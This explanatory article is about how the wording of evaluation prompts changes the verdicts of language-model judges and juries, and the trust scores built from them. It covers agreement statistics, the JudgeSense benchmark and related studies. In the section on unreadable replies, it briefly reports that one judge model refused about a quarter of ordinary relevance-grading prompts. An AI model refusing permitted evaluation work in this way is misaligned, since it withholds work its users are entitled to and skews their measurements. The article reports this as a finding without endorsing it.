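# How the wording of evaluation prompts affects juries of language models and the trust scores built on them

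## How a jury of language models turns a prompt into a trust score

A jury of language models is a group of models that all grade the same piece of work, usually an answer written by another language model. Each member is a *judge*. It receives an *evaluation prompt*, which sets out the question to decide, the criteria, the scale and the form of the reply. Software combines the judges' verdicts on each answer into a single verdict, then combines the verdicts on many answers into a *trust score*, a number that people use to decide how far to rely on a model or an agent (a model that also acts through tools, for instance by running code).

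People build juries of language models mostly because there is too much for experts to grade. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records and needed four scores for each result, or 12,000 in total. Expert panels could not supply that many, so the study used three language models and averaged their scores.

The judges in a jury normally read the same evaluation prompt. If one judge makes a mistake on its own, the others can outvote it, but if the prompt causes the mistake, all of them may make the same one, which is a *shared prompt error*.

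### Where juries came from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made it respectable to use a single language model as a judge. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with a follow-up each, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with those of 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. The researchers also documented considerable problems, including sensitivity to the order of the answers. When they swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%.

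In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on a single model as judge, because a model tends to favour its own output. They replaced GPT-4 with a "Panel of LLm evaluators" made up of three smaller models from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). They took the panel's majority verdict on right-or-wrong questions and averaged its scores on questions rated from 1 to 5. In their main tests, the panel tracked human judgement more closely than GPT-4 did, at a seventh to an eighth of the price.

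### The evaluation prompt and its parts

The short prompt below is an invented example. The letters mark four parts that its writer could have handled differently.

> (a) How good is the answer below? (b) Judge mainly whether it is accurate, and also whether it is clear. (c) Give a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). (d) Reply with the number only.

| Part | What a rewrite might change | MT-Bench's default for grading a single answer |
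|---|---|---|
| (a) Phrasing | "Rate the quality of the answer below" | Asks the model to act as an impartial judge |
| (b) Criteria and emphasis | Put clarity first, or drop "mainly" | Six factors, from helpfulness to level of detail, unranked |
| (c) Scale | Use 1 to 10, or pass and fail; describe the middle scores | 1 to 10, with no description of any score |
| (d) Answer format | Ask for reasons before the number | A short explanation, then the number in double brackets |

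Parts (b) and (c) form the *rubric*, which sets out the criteria and what earns each score. *Wording sensitivity* is the change in a judge's verdicts when someone rewords the prompt but means to ask the same thing. Editing (a) or (d) seems to leave the request the same, while editing (b) seems to change it, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) treat "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" as the same question. They acknowledge that this equivalence is an assumption, though most readers would accept it.

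A judge can also change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. According to *Model Grading*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, providers often run models with some randomness by default, so grades for borderline answers can differ from run to run. Any claim about the effect of wording therefore needs a *repeat baseline*, which is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it gets the identical prompt twice.

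### From the prompt to the score

The process starts with a prompt template. Inspect's template has slots for the question, the answer, the grading criterion and the instructions, which the software fills in for each item. Normally, only the model varies from judge to judge. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual page for a jury tool that tests agents, states, "Each judge receives the same trajectory, system prompt, and rubric." (The trajectory is the record of what the agent did.) If a user adds extra instructions, the tool appends them to every judge's prompt. The code for building a jury in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* loops over a list of models and changes only the model's name. In TruLens' *LLM Jury*, documentation for another evaluation library, the jury calls the same grading method on every member. TruLens urges users to diversify their juries by mixing model families.

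There are exceptions, such as *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024), which gave three small models three different prompts for deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search query and then pooled the results.

Next, the software has to find the verdict in each reply. Inspect looks for the last grade in the text, and if it finds none, that judge casts no vote. A majority still requires more than half of the full panel, so with three judges, one pass, one fail and one unreadable reply leave the answer unscored, and the final metrics exclude it. Microsoft's tool instead drops the failed judge and combines the remaining verdicts. The answer format set by the prompt therefore affects which judges and which items count. If a judge's replies are unreadable mainly on long or difficult answers, the score will be based mostly on the easier ones.

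The tool then combines the judges' scores into one. In Microsoft's sample run, an agent explains binary search, a way of finding an entry in a sorted list, and three judges score the explanation 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The default rule takes the mean, 0.73. The tool's other rules would give 0.80 (the median), 0.60 (the lowest score) or 1 (a majority vote, since all three scores are above the pass mark of 0.5).

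The last step turns many combined verdicts into a trust score. The simplest method is to average them, which works the same way whether the verdicts come from one judge or a jury. Zheng and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the only judge, averaged 160 ratings per model, one for each turn of 80 two-turn questions, and got scores from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also shows how to compute a pass rate, the share of items that score at or above a cut-off. The choice of method affects how much a change in the prompt changes the trust score. If a stricter phrasing lowers every combined verdict by 0.1, the average also falls by 0.1. A pass rate with a cut-off of 0.5 loses only the items that had scored at least 0.5 but less than 0.6, which could be none of the items or most of them. More elaborate trust scores, such as EigenTrust, which weights each rater by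 the trust it receives from the others, add further steps between the verdicts and the final score.

### How researchers measure agreement

The 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported is a *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand, but chance agreement can inflate it. If two judges each passed 90 of the same 100 answers at random, they would both pass about 81 and both fail about one, so they would agree on about 82.

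Cohen's kappa subtracts that free agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the two judges agree on 86 answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each judge had passed only half the answers, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, and the same 86 agreements would give a kappa of 0.72.

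In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they take the gap as a sign of how badly raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Chance probably explains only about half of the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that humans called ties when they compute the percentage, but apparently include them when they compute kappa. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 66% of votes, which would give a kappa of 0.49 if the three verdicts were equally common.

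Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to a whole jury. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a statistics package, defines it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing, and can account for how far apart two scores are. On the interval setting that UK AISI offers, disagreement grows with the square of the difference, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4.

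The founding paper on juries, by Verga and colleagues, showed that whether a jury or a single judge agreed better with human graders could depend on the prompt. On a set of real search questions, their panel reached a kappa of 0.763 with human graders, against 0.627 for GPT-4. They then rewrote the prompt to suit GPT-4, telling it in effect to match meanings and stop overthinking, and its kappa rose to 0.725. With the same prompt, the panel fell to 0.699, below GPT-4, mainly because GPT-3.5 dropped from 0.729 to 0.509. The panel still scores higher if each side gets its better prompt, but Verga and colleagues had chosen the first prompt because it gave the best average agreement across all their judges on a small sample of human labels.

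Rahmani and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with human labels varied with the prompt. Llama-3-8B, a small model, had a kappa of 0.05, 0.17 or 0.24 across three prompts. Those prompts differ in method as well as phrasing (one splits relevance into several criteria, another starts with a yes-or-no question), so the spread is an upper limit on the effect of phrasing alone. Pooling the three sets of verdicts gave a kappa of 0.24 at best, about the same as the best prompt alone.

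### Agreement and discrimination

*Inter-judge agreement* is how far the judges in a jury give the same verdicts as each other. *Human agreement* is how far their verdicts match those of human raters. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate better work from worse. A jury can do well on one of these and fail on another, as two imaginary juries of five judges show:

| | Weak answer | Middling answer | Strong answer |
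|---|---|---|---|
| First jury | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Second jury | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 4 |

The first jury agrees perfectly but does not distinguish between the answers. In the second, any two judges give the same score only 40% of the time, yet every judge ranks the answers correctly, and the average scores are 1.4, 2.6 and 4.4. Kappa is undefined for the first jury because when both raters always give the same verdict, chance agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records as 0 by convention. Percent agreement does not show that a jury is failing to distinguish between answers. A new prompt that nudges every judge towards a safe 4 will raise it, and someone who tunes prompts for agreement alone could mistake this for an improvement.

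Judges that agree closely with each other may still disagree with people. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the three judges agreed so closely that the median of their scores had no clear advantage over the mean, yet the jury was consistently stricter than the expert panels. The researchers later calibrated the jury on 300 of the panels' scores. If a jury is equally strict with every model, the models' ranking doesn't change, but many of them could fail a fixed pass mark.

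A jury can also agree with humans more closely than its judges agree with one another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, while kappa between their majority vote and the human consensus was 0.74. The best single judge reached 0.75, so the jury did no better than that judge, but someone without human labels would not have known which judge to pick. The overall figure does not show that the jury's kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

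"Agreement with humans" also needs a precise definition. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on 51%.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but markedly favoured an answer because of its position. Systematic bias recurs on every run and so looks like consistency, which is why reliability analysis misses it (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Reliability*). Biases that judges share also reduce the information a jury provides. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimates that 32 judges provide about two *effective votes*, meaning that they carry as much information as about two independent judges.

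### Four views of wording

When a judge's verdict changes with the wording of the prompt, Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the change as measurement error, because the judge is then partly measuring the wording. They are responding to Hua and colleagues, who argue that wording matters less than reported, since much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid ways of scoring a model's answers. Another view is that the prompt defines what the jury measures, so two wordings produce two measurements and neither has to be wrong. Others accept that a poor prompt harms the results but expect to correct for it after the judging by adding judges, giving more weight to the trustworthy ones, or using a sample of human labels.

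## The view that wording is a measurement error

A measurement should depend on the thing measured, not on incidental features of the instrument. Suppose a judge gives a summary 4 when asked to "rate the coherence" and 3 when asked to "score the coherence". The summary and the request are the same, so part of the score must come from the phrasing. Most teams write one prompt and never see the verdicts another phrasing would have produced, so they don't notice the error in the trust score.

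Psychologists use generalizability theory to split the variation in a set of scores by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate how appropriately second-language speakers express themselves. Some of the variation reflects real differences between the responses, which the researcher wants to measure. But a prompt can also make a judge harsher towards every response, or make it favour some responses and so change their ranking.

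Rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal either problem, just as it doesn't reveal other systematic biases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that anyone who deploys a judge settles on one phrasing, so the judge's scores include that phrasing's error.

### Why averages hide the problem

A correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings is weak evidence for the judge's prompt, because verdicts can change with the wording even when the correlation barely does. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) took judge prompts from earlier research, used a language model to write four rephrasings of each, and gave all five versions to five judges. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the original prompt's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and the best prompt's scores at 0.44,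 0.49 and 0.49. But kappa between the verdicts averaged 0.40 across the five wordings (the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24), compared with 0.89 when a judge got the same prompt five times.

Both results can be true, because two sets of scores can each match human ratings moderately well and still match each other badly. If each set correlates with the human ratings at r, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. This minimum is −0.52 for r = 0.49, and only 0.62 even for r = 0.90.

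Averages also hide changes that cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two other OpenAI models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics requests. When Yorke ran the default prompt again, the overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of the requests. Between two of these identical runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. New criteria that put accuracy first lowered the score by half a point but changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than the average for reruns of the two prompts. Yorke changed the criteria as well as the wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewording alone matters.

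Cancellation of errors is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better overall. It doesn't help when individual verdicts have consequences, such as when they decide which replies go to a safety reviewer. Even overall scores can move enough to matter if the models are close. Three identical runs of Yorke's default prompt ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under five wordings. On one question-answering task, GPT-4o's place ranged from first to third and a Qwen model's from first to fourth, while on one dialogue task the ranking never changed. They compared rankings only across wordings, so ordinary noise could account for some of the reversals.

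### How JudgeSense separates wording from noise

To find out how much wording matters, researchers have to compare individual verdicts and subtract the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense to do this. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks:

- *Factuality:* decide whether a statement is true (250 items).
- *Coherence:* rate a summary from 1 to 5 (250 items).
- *Relevance:* choose the passage that better fits a medical search query (250 items).
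- *Preference:* choose the better of two chatbot replies (130 items).

For each task, the researchers wrote five prompts meant to be equivalent and assigned two of them to each item. One coherence prompt begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another begins "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)". Both then include an instruction to reply with only the number.

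They ran 25 judges from eight developers and issued each prompt twice. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. (Some randomness remains because of how providers run the models.) The main result for each judge and task, which the researchers call ΔJSS, is a subtraction:

ΔJSS = agreement across the two wordings − repeat baseline

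Agreement across wordings is the share of items on which the two prompts led to the same verdict. The repeat baseline here is the share on which a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, averaged over the two prompts. If a judge agrees with itself on 80% of items across wordings and on 95% when the prompt is identical, ΔJSS is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15.

A little algebra shows what this number captures. Suppose that on a given item the judge returns verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, and that the runs are independent. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp_k², and two runs of the second with probability Σq_k². One run of each agrees with probability Σp_k q_k. The expected value of ΔJSS on that item is therefore

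Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

The two sides are equal because (p_k − q_k)² expands to p_k² − 2p_k q_k + q_k². The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the judge's two answer distributions.

Suppose a judge answers yes with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, and otherwise answers no. The two wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The first wording agrees with itself with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.52, so the repeat baseline is their average, 0.67. Agreement between the wordings is therefore 0.09 below the baseline, which matches the formula, since half of 0.3² + 0.3² is 0.09.

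The expected loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Whether a statistical test rejects a loss of exactly zero therefore depends more on the sample size than on the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and also test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect they consider meaningful in practice.

In the example, "yes" is the more likely verdict under both wordings, and only the judge's consistency changes. The measure counts that change as a loss caused by rewording. Yorke's comparison with reruns is the same quantity with the sign reversed, and Yorke states that a prompt that only makes the judge more consistent will register as an effect.

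### What rewording costs

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss | Established as above 0.02 after clustering by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 0.034 | No |

A loss of 0.181 means that about 18 more summaries in every 100 changed rating when the wording changed than when the same prompt ran twice. For factuality, the difference is about six in 100.

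The last column deals with the fact that the judges are not all independent. Seven of the 25 are Alibaba's Qwen models, and models from one developer share training data and methods. If every judge counts as independent, all four losses are clearly above 0.02. Once the analysis allows for grouping by developer, preference just misses that threshold and relevance falls well short. The threshold is open to question, because the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass. But the small average loss for relevance is not good evidence that judges of relevance are stable, because more than half of the individual estimates came from tests too weak to detect an effect of the estimated size.

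Coherence stands out partly because it is rated on a five-point scale, which gives each judge more ways to be inconsistent. To check this, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two groups, with 4 and 5 counting as high and 1 to 3 as low. The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or from about three times the loss on factuality to about 1.3 times. A different dividing line would have given a different figure, and regrouping existing ratings is not the same as giving judges another scale from the start, as studies of scale choice do. Still, the scale probably accounts for more than half of what looked like a special weakness in judging coherence.

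The full 0.181 still applies to anyone who has to use a five-point scale, though most of the changed ratings seem to have moved by only one point. Two-way verdicts, by contrast, can hide instability, because a rewording that turns a confident yes into a hesitant one leaves the recorded verdict unchanged.

The loss on coherence also varied between judges, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Choosing a different judge could therefore matter as much as changing the scale, at least for this task.

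ΔJSS does not use the correct answers, so a low loss is no evidence of accuracy. On coherence, the most accurate judge matched the rounded average of the human ratings on 45.2% of summaries, while answering 4 every time would have matched it on 34.8%.

Some of the measured loss comes from replies that the software could not read, since Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance, where 32.7% of replies were unreadable in one arm of the test and 12.2% in the other, probably because some prompts did not require a one-letter answer. The researchers do not treat this result as evidence about wording, and it is the kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues stress in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). The same judge refused to answer 24.7% of the relevance prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Bellibatlu and colleagues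 leave refusals out of the calculation, but they warn that rewording can change whether a judge answers at all, and that a measure based only on completed verdicts would miss this.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

ΔJSS squares the differences between probabilities, so the same drop in pass rate can produce a smaller loss for a noisy judge than for a consistent one. If a rewording makes a perfectly consistent judge stricter and lowers its pass rate by 30 percentage points, 30 in every 100 answers change from pass to fail, and the loss is 0.30. If the rewording lowers a noisy judge's chance of passing each answer from 0.65 to 0.35, its pass rate also drops by 30 points and its most likely verdict changes on every answer, but the loss is only 0.09.

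Similarly, in the experiment, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 62.8% of items across wordings and 63.0% when the prompt was identical, a loss of 0.002. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same rating on 77.2% across wordings and 99.2% on repeats, a loss of 0.220. By this measure Llama looks about a hundred times as sensitive to wording, although DeepSeek's ratings changed more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results with a repeat baseline below 0.90, and they excluded 11 of the 98 results from the averages. Including them would lower the coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and change the other losses by at most 0.005.

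Noise also makes it hard to tell whether larger models are more stable. The researchers compared three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Size did not predict stability on factuality, where the losses were 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044, or on relevance, where they were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036. On coherence, agreement across wordings rose with size, from 0.560 to 0.576 to 0.704, but the repeat baseline rose more, from 0.728 to 0.780 to 0.976, so the measured loss grew from 0.168 to 0.272. This does not prove that larger models are more sensitive, because the baselines of the two smaller models fall below the 0.90 cut-off and the comparison covers only three models from one family.

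The clearest demonstration comes from running one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two ways. The researchers first called it directly through its developer's API, then ran the same items through an agent harness, which is software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature.

| Task | Route | Agreement across wordings | Repeat baseline | Loss |
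|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Coherence | Harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |
| Factuality | Direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
| Factuality | Harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.010 |

In the harness, the judge's ratings became much less consistent, but its apparent sensitivity to wording fell. The loss shrank by 40% to 86% across all four tasks. The test covers only one judge and one harness, but that is enough reason to distrust a stability figure measured in one set-up when the judge will be used in another.

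Repeat baselines vary widely even without a harness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same infrastructure, changed 5% to 10%. The prompt also affects the baseline. Yorke's GPT-4.1 judge changed 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun of the default prompt, which requests reasons before the verdict, but 2.0% to 7.0% with prompts that requested the verdict alone. A baseline measured for one judge and prompt is therefore a poor substitute for one measured for another.

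### Whether the majority verdict changes

A team could reduce the noise by running each prompt many times and taking the most common verdict. Yagubyan did this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict, so 40 votes for A, eight for B and two ties give a flip rate of 20%.

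The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest rate was 56%, and rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in most evaluations. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The trials also presented the two answers in random order, so some flips may reflect sensitivity to order as well as noise.

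Repetition did help, and on average the most common verdict over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But repetition only identifies the verdict that the judge tends to give under a particular prompt. To see whether another prompt would change the verdict, Yagubyan ran two templates 20 times each on ten of the questions with both judges. The majority verdict differed between templates in five of the 20 pairs of question and judge, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

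Noise probably explains only about one of the five. Yagubyan estimates that a 20-trial majority differs from the 50-trial majority about 3% of the time, so two 20-trial majorities would differ from each other roughly 6% of the time, or about once in 20 cases. But the sample is so small that, even if all 20 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 47%.

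The two templates also differ in more than wording. One tells the judge to compare the answers on "overall quality, helpfulness, correctness, and completeness". The other omits that list, asks which answer better satisfies the user's request, and tells the judge to think step by step. A judge could reasonably prefer the more complete answer under the first template and the more direct answer under the second, although Yagubyan calls the two semantically equivalent. The 25% is therefore better read as the effect of switching between two plausible prompts than of paraphrasing one.

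### How the first version of JudgeSense failed

Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw the results of their first version because one of the original factuality prompts reversed the meaning of the answers. It asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, whereas under the other prompts "yes" did. The study therefore counted a judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly as contradicting itself. Every judge seemed to change its verdict at almost the same rate. Real sensitivity to wording would have varied between models, so the fault had to lie in the prompt.

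Another mistake made judges look better than they were. In the tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first. A judge that ignored the content and always chose the first candidate would have been perfectly consistent and accurate, and most judges did get a perfect consistency score. The rebuilt version presents each pair in both orders, so always choosing the first candidate is right exactly half the time.

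The first version also tested only three judges, all from one developer. They behaved alike, and the researchers concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. When they tested 25 judges, the differences between judges were about as large as the differences between tasks, and they withdrew the claim.

The rebuild also had faults at first. The software assigned prompts to items in a pattern that matched the alternation of true and false statements, so the pair of prompts revealed the right answer. Some preference items also had contradictory labels. All the existing checks had passed. The researchers found the problems by calculating how well a rule that requires no understanding of the task would score. In the final version, for instance, always choosing the longer reply gives the right answer on 50.8% of preference comparisons, which is close to chance.

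### Whether the paired prompts mean the same thing

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, because the researchers could reach the GPT family only through a subscription harness whose settings they could not see. They also dropped three flagship models because of cost, so the judges are mostly small or mid-sized. Subasic and colleagues tested GPT-4o and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which had kappas of 0.42 and 0.44 across wordings. The average for all five of their judges was 0.40, so OpenAI's models seem to be sensitive to wording too.

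A more serious gap for juries is that JudgeSense scores each judge separately, so the average losses do not show whether a rewording causes the judges to make the same errors or changes different judges' judgments on different items.

The argument also depends on the prompts in each pair being equivalent, and nobody outside the project has checked the 40 pairs in the rebuilt JudgeSense. Bellibatlu and colleagues print all the prompts so that readers can decide. Most look like plain restatements, but reading difficulty differs by as much as 3.7 US school grades within a pair, and the search query appears near the start of one relevance prompt and almost halfway through another.

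Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate how far each pair of prompts set the same evaluation task. The average was 76 out of 100, which is fairly high but leaves room for differences in meaning. One prompt reads "Is the response understandable?" and its rephrasing reads "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" A reply can be understandable without being easy to follow, so a judge that answers yes to the first and no to the second may be right both times. Kappa across the wordings of this criterion was 0.31, lower than the average. By the standard in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, so a changed verdict is not an error.

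Differences in meaning probably do not explain most of the instability, however. Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to ten human annotators, who rated 650 items. If the rewordings had substantially changed the task, the annotators' ratings should have diverged as well. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the measure, and the remaining disagreement probably includes ordinary differences of opinion as well as any effect of the wording.

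## The view that wording matters less than reported

Researchers who hold this view accept that rewording a prompt changes verdicts. They argue that crude scoring exaggerates the effect, that people react to rewording too, and that other choices, such as which model judges, change scores more.

### How rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity

If the correct option is "A" and a reworded prompt leads a model to reply "(1)" or write the option out in full, software that looks for the letter will mark a correct answer as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues examined how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring errors like this. They ran seven models (four small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the way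 they requested an answer.

They then scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the older method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, and for open-ended ones it used fixed rules to match the reply to the correct answer. In the newer method, a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and assessed whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

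Under the older method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates rank the models identically.

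| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has no older scoring method, and its correlation was 0.81 when the judge scored it. The MATH result is the most informative. Its software already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and the judge made no difference, as one would expect if rigid scoring caused the instability elsewhere.

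GPQA Diamond fits the argument less well, because a rank correlation of 0.50 still means a fairly unstable ranking. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for all seven models, but the three they added are commercial models, probably much stronger than the small ones. Adding clearly stronger models raises a rank correlation even if the order of the weaker ones stays just as unstable.

Human annotators then checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. The model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. This is a strict test, since a single deviation fails it. Kappa across the templates was 0.81. Two yes-or-no verdicts can disagree by chance at most half the time, so two templates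 picked at random disagreed on at most about 9% of the questions (0.19 × 0.5).

This is good evidence that earlier work overstated how much wording affects the models *being tested*. But Hua and colleagues never reworded the judge's prompt, apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. Their judge's task was also easy, because it was given the correct answer. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Juries often grade summaries or advice with no single correct answer, and an experiment with an answer key can't show how stable their grades are on those tasks. One finding does carry over to judges, since unreadable replies also inflated some of the losses in JudgeSense.

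### Whether people react to rewording too

If people also answer differently when their instructions change, a model judge that does the same may only be behaving like the people it replaces. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving the same reworded instructions to people and models. They wrote a base prompt for each of four labelling tasks and made about 40 variants of it. They expected people to ignore some changes, such as synonyms, typos, punctuation and the order of the labels, and expected others to matter, such as new labels, added definitions or a request for a confidence score. Five open models labelled each text 100 times under each variant.

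The human part of the study covered two of the tasks: rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task used the base prompt and nine variants. Ten annotators labelled each text under each prompt, and no annotator saw more than one prompt per task.

The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate, to measure how far the answers under each variant differed from those under the base prompt. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The human distributions were based on ten answers rather than 100, so they would differ noticeably even with identical instructions, and the higher average doesn't show that people are more sensitive. The choice of variant seemed to affect people much less, as the divergence's standard deviation across variants was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. However, noise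 from the small groups may hide real differences between variants.

Li and colleagues did not give the base prompt to a second group of people, so the study has no human repeat baseline. They relied on a significance test instead. Here are the results for offensiveness:

| Change to the prompt | Average divergence, five models | Significant change in people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finer set of labels | 0.47 | Yes |
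| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Yes |
| Labels of different intensity | 0.33 | Yes |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | Yes |
| Definitions of the task and labels | 0.27 | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | No |
| Typos in the labels | 0.23 | No |
| Different conjunction | 0.06 | No |
| "Be careful" | 0.09 | No |

In the emotion task, replacing the labels with synonyms had the clearest effect on both people and models. Typos in the labels and a request to be careful also changed people's answers, though the request barely affected the models. According to the paper's abstract, typos and reversed labels affected people less than models, but each had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks.

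Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. The true number of effects may be smaller, because the test treats all answers as independent. Each annotator labelled 20 texts, so a few unusually strict annotators in one group could produce a difference.

Changing the labels therefore affects both people and models, so responding to new labels is not a weakness peculiar to language models. But most of these changes also alter the question. For example, choosing from six grades of offensiveness is a different task from choosing from four. The capitals are a better test of wording alone, and they shifted the models' answers without a detectable effect on people. A different conjunction had little effect on either group.

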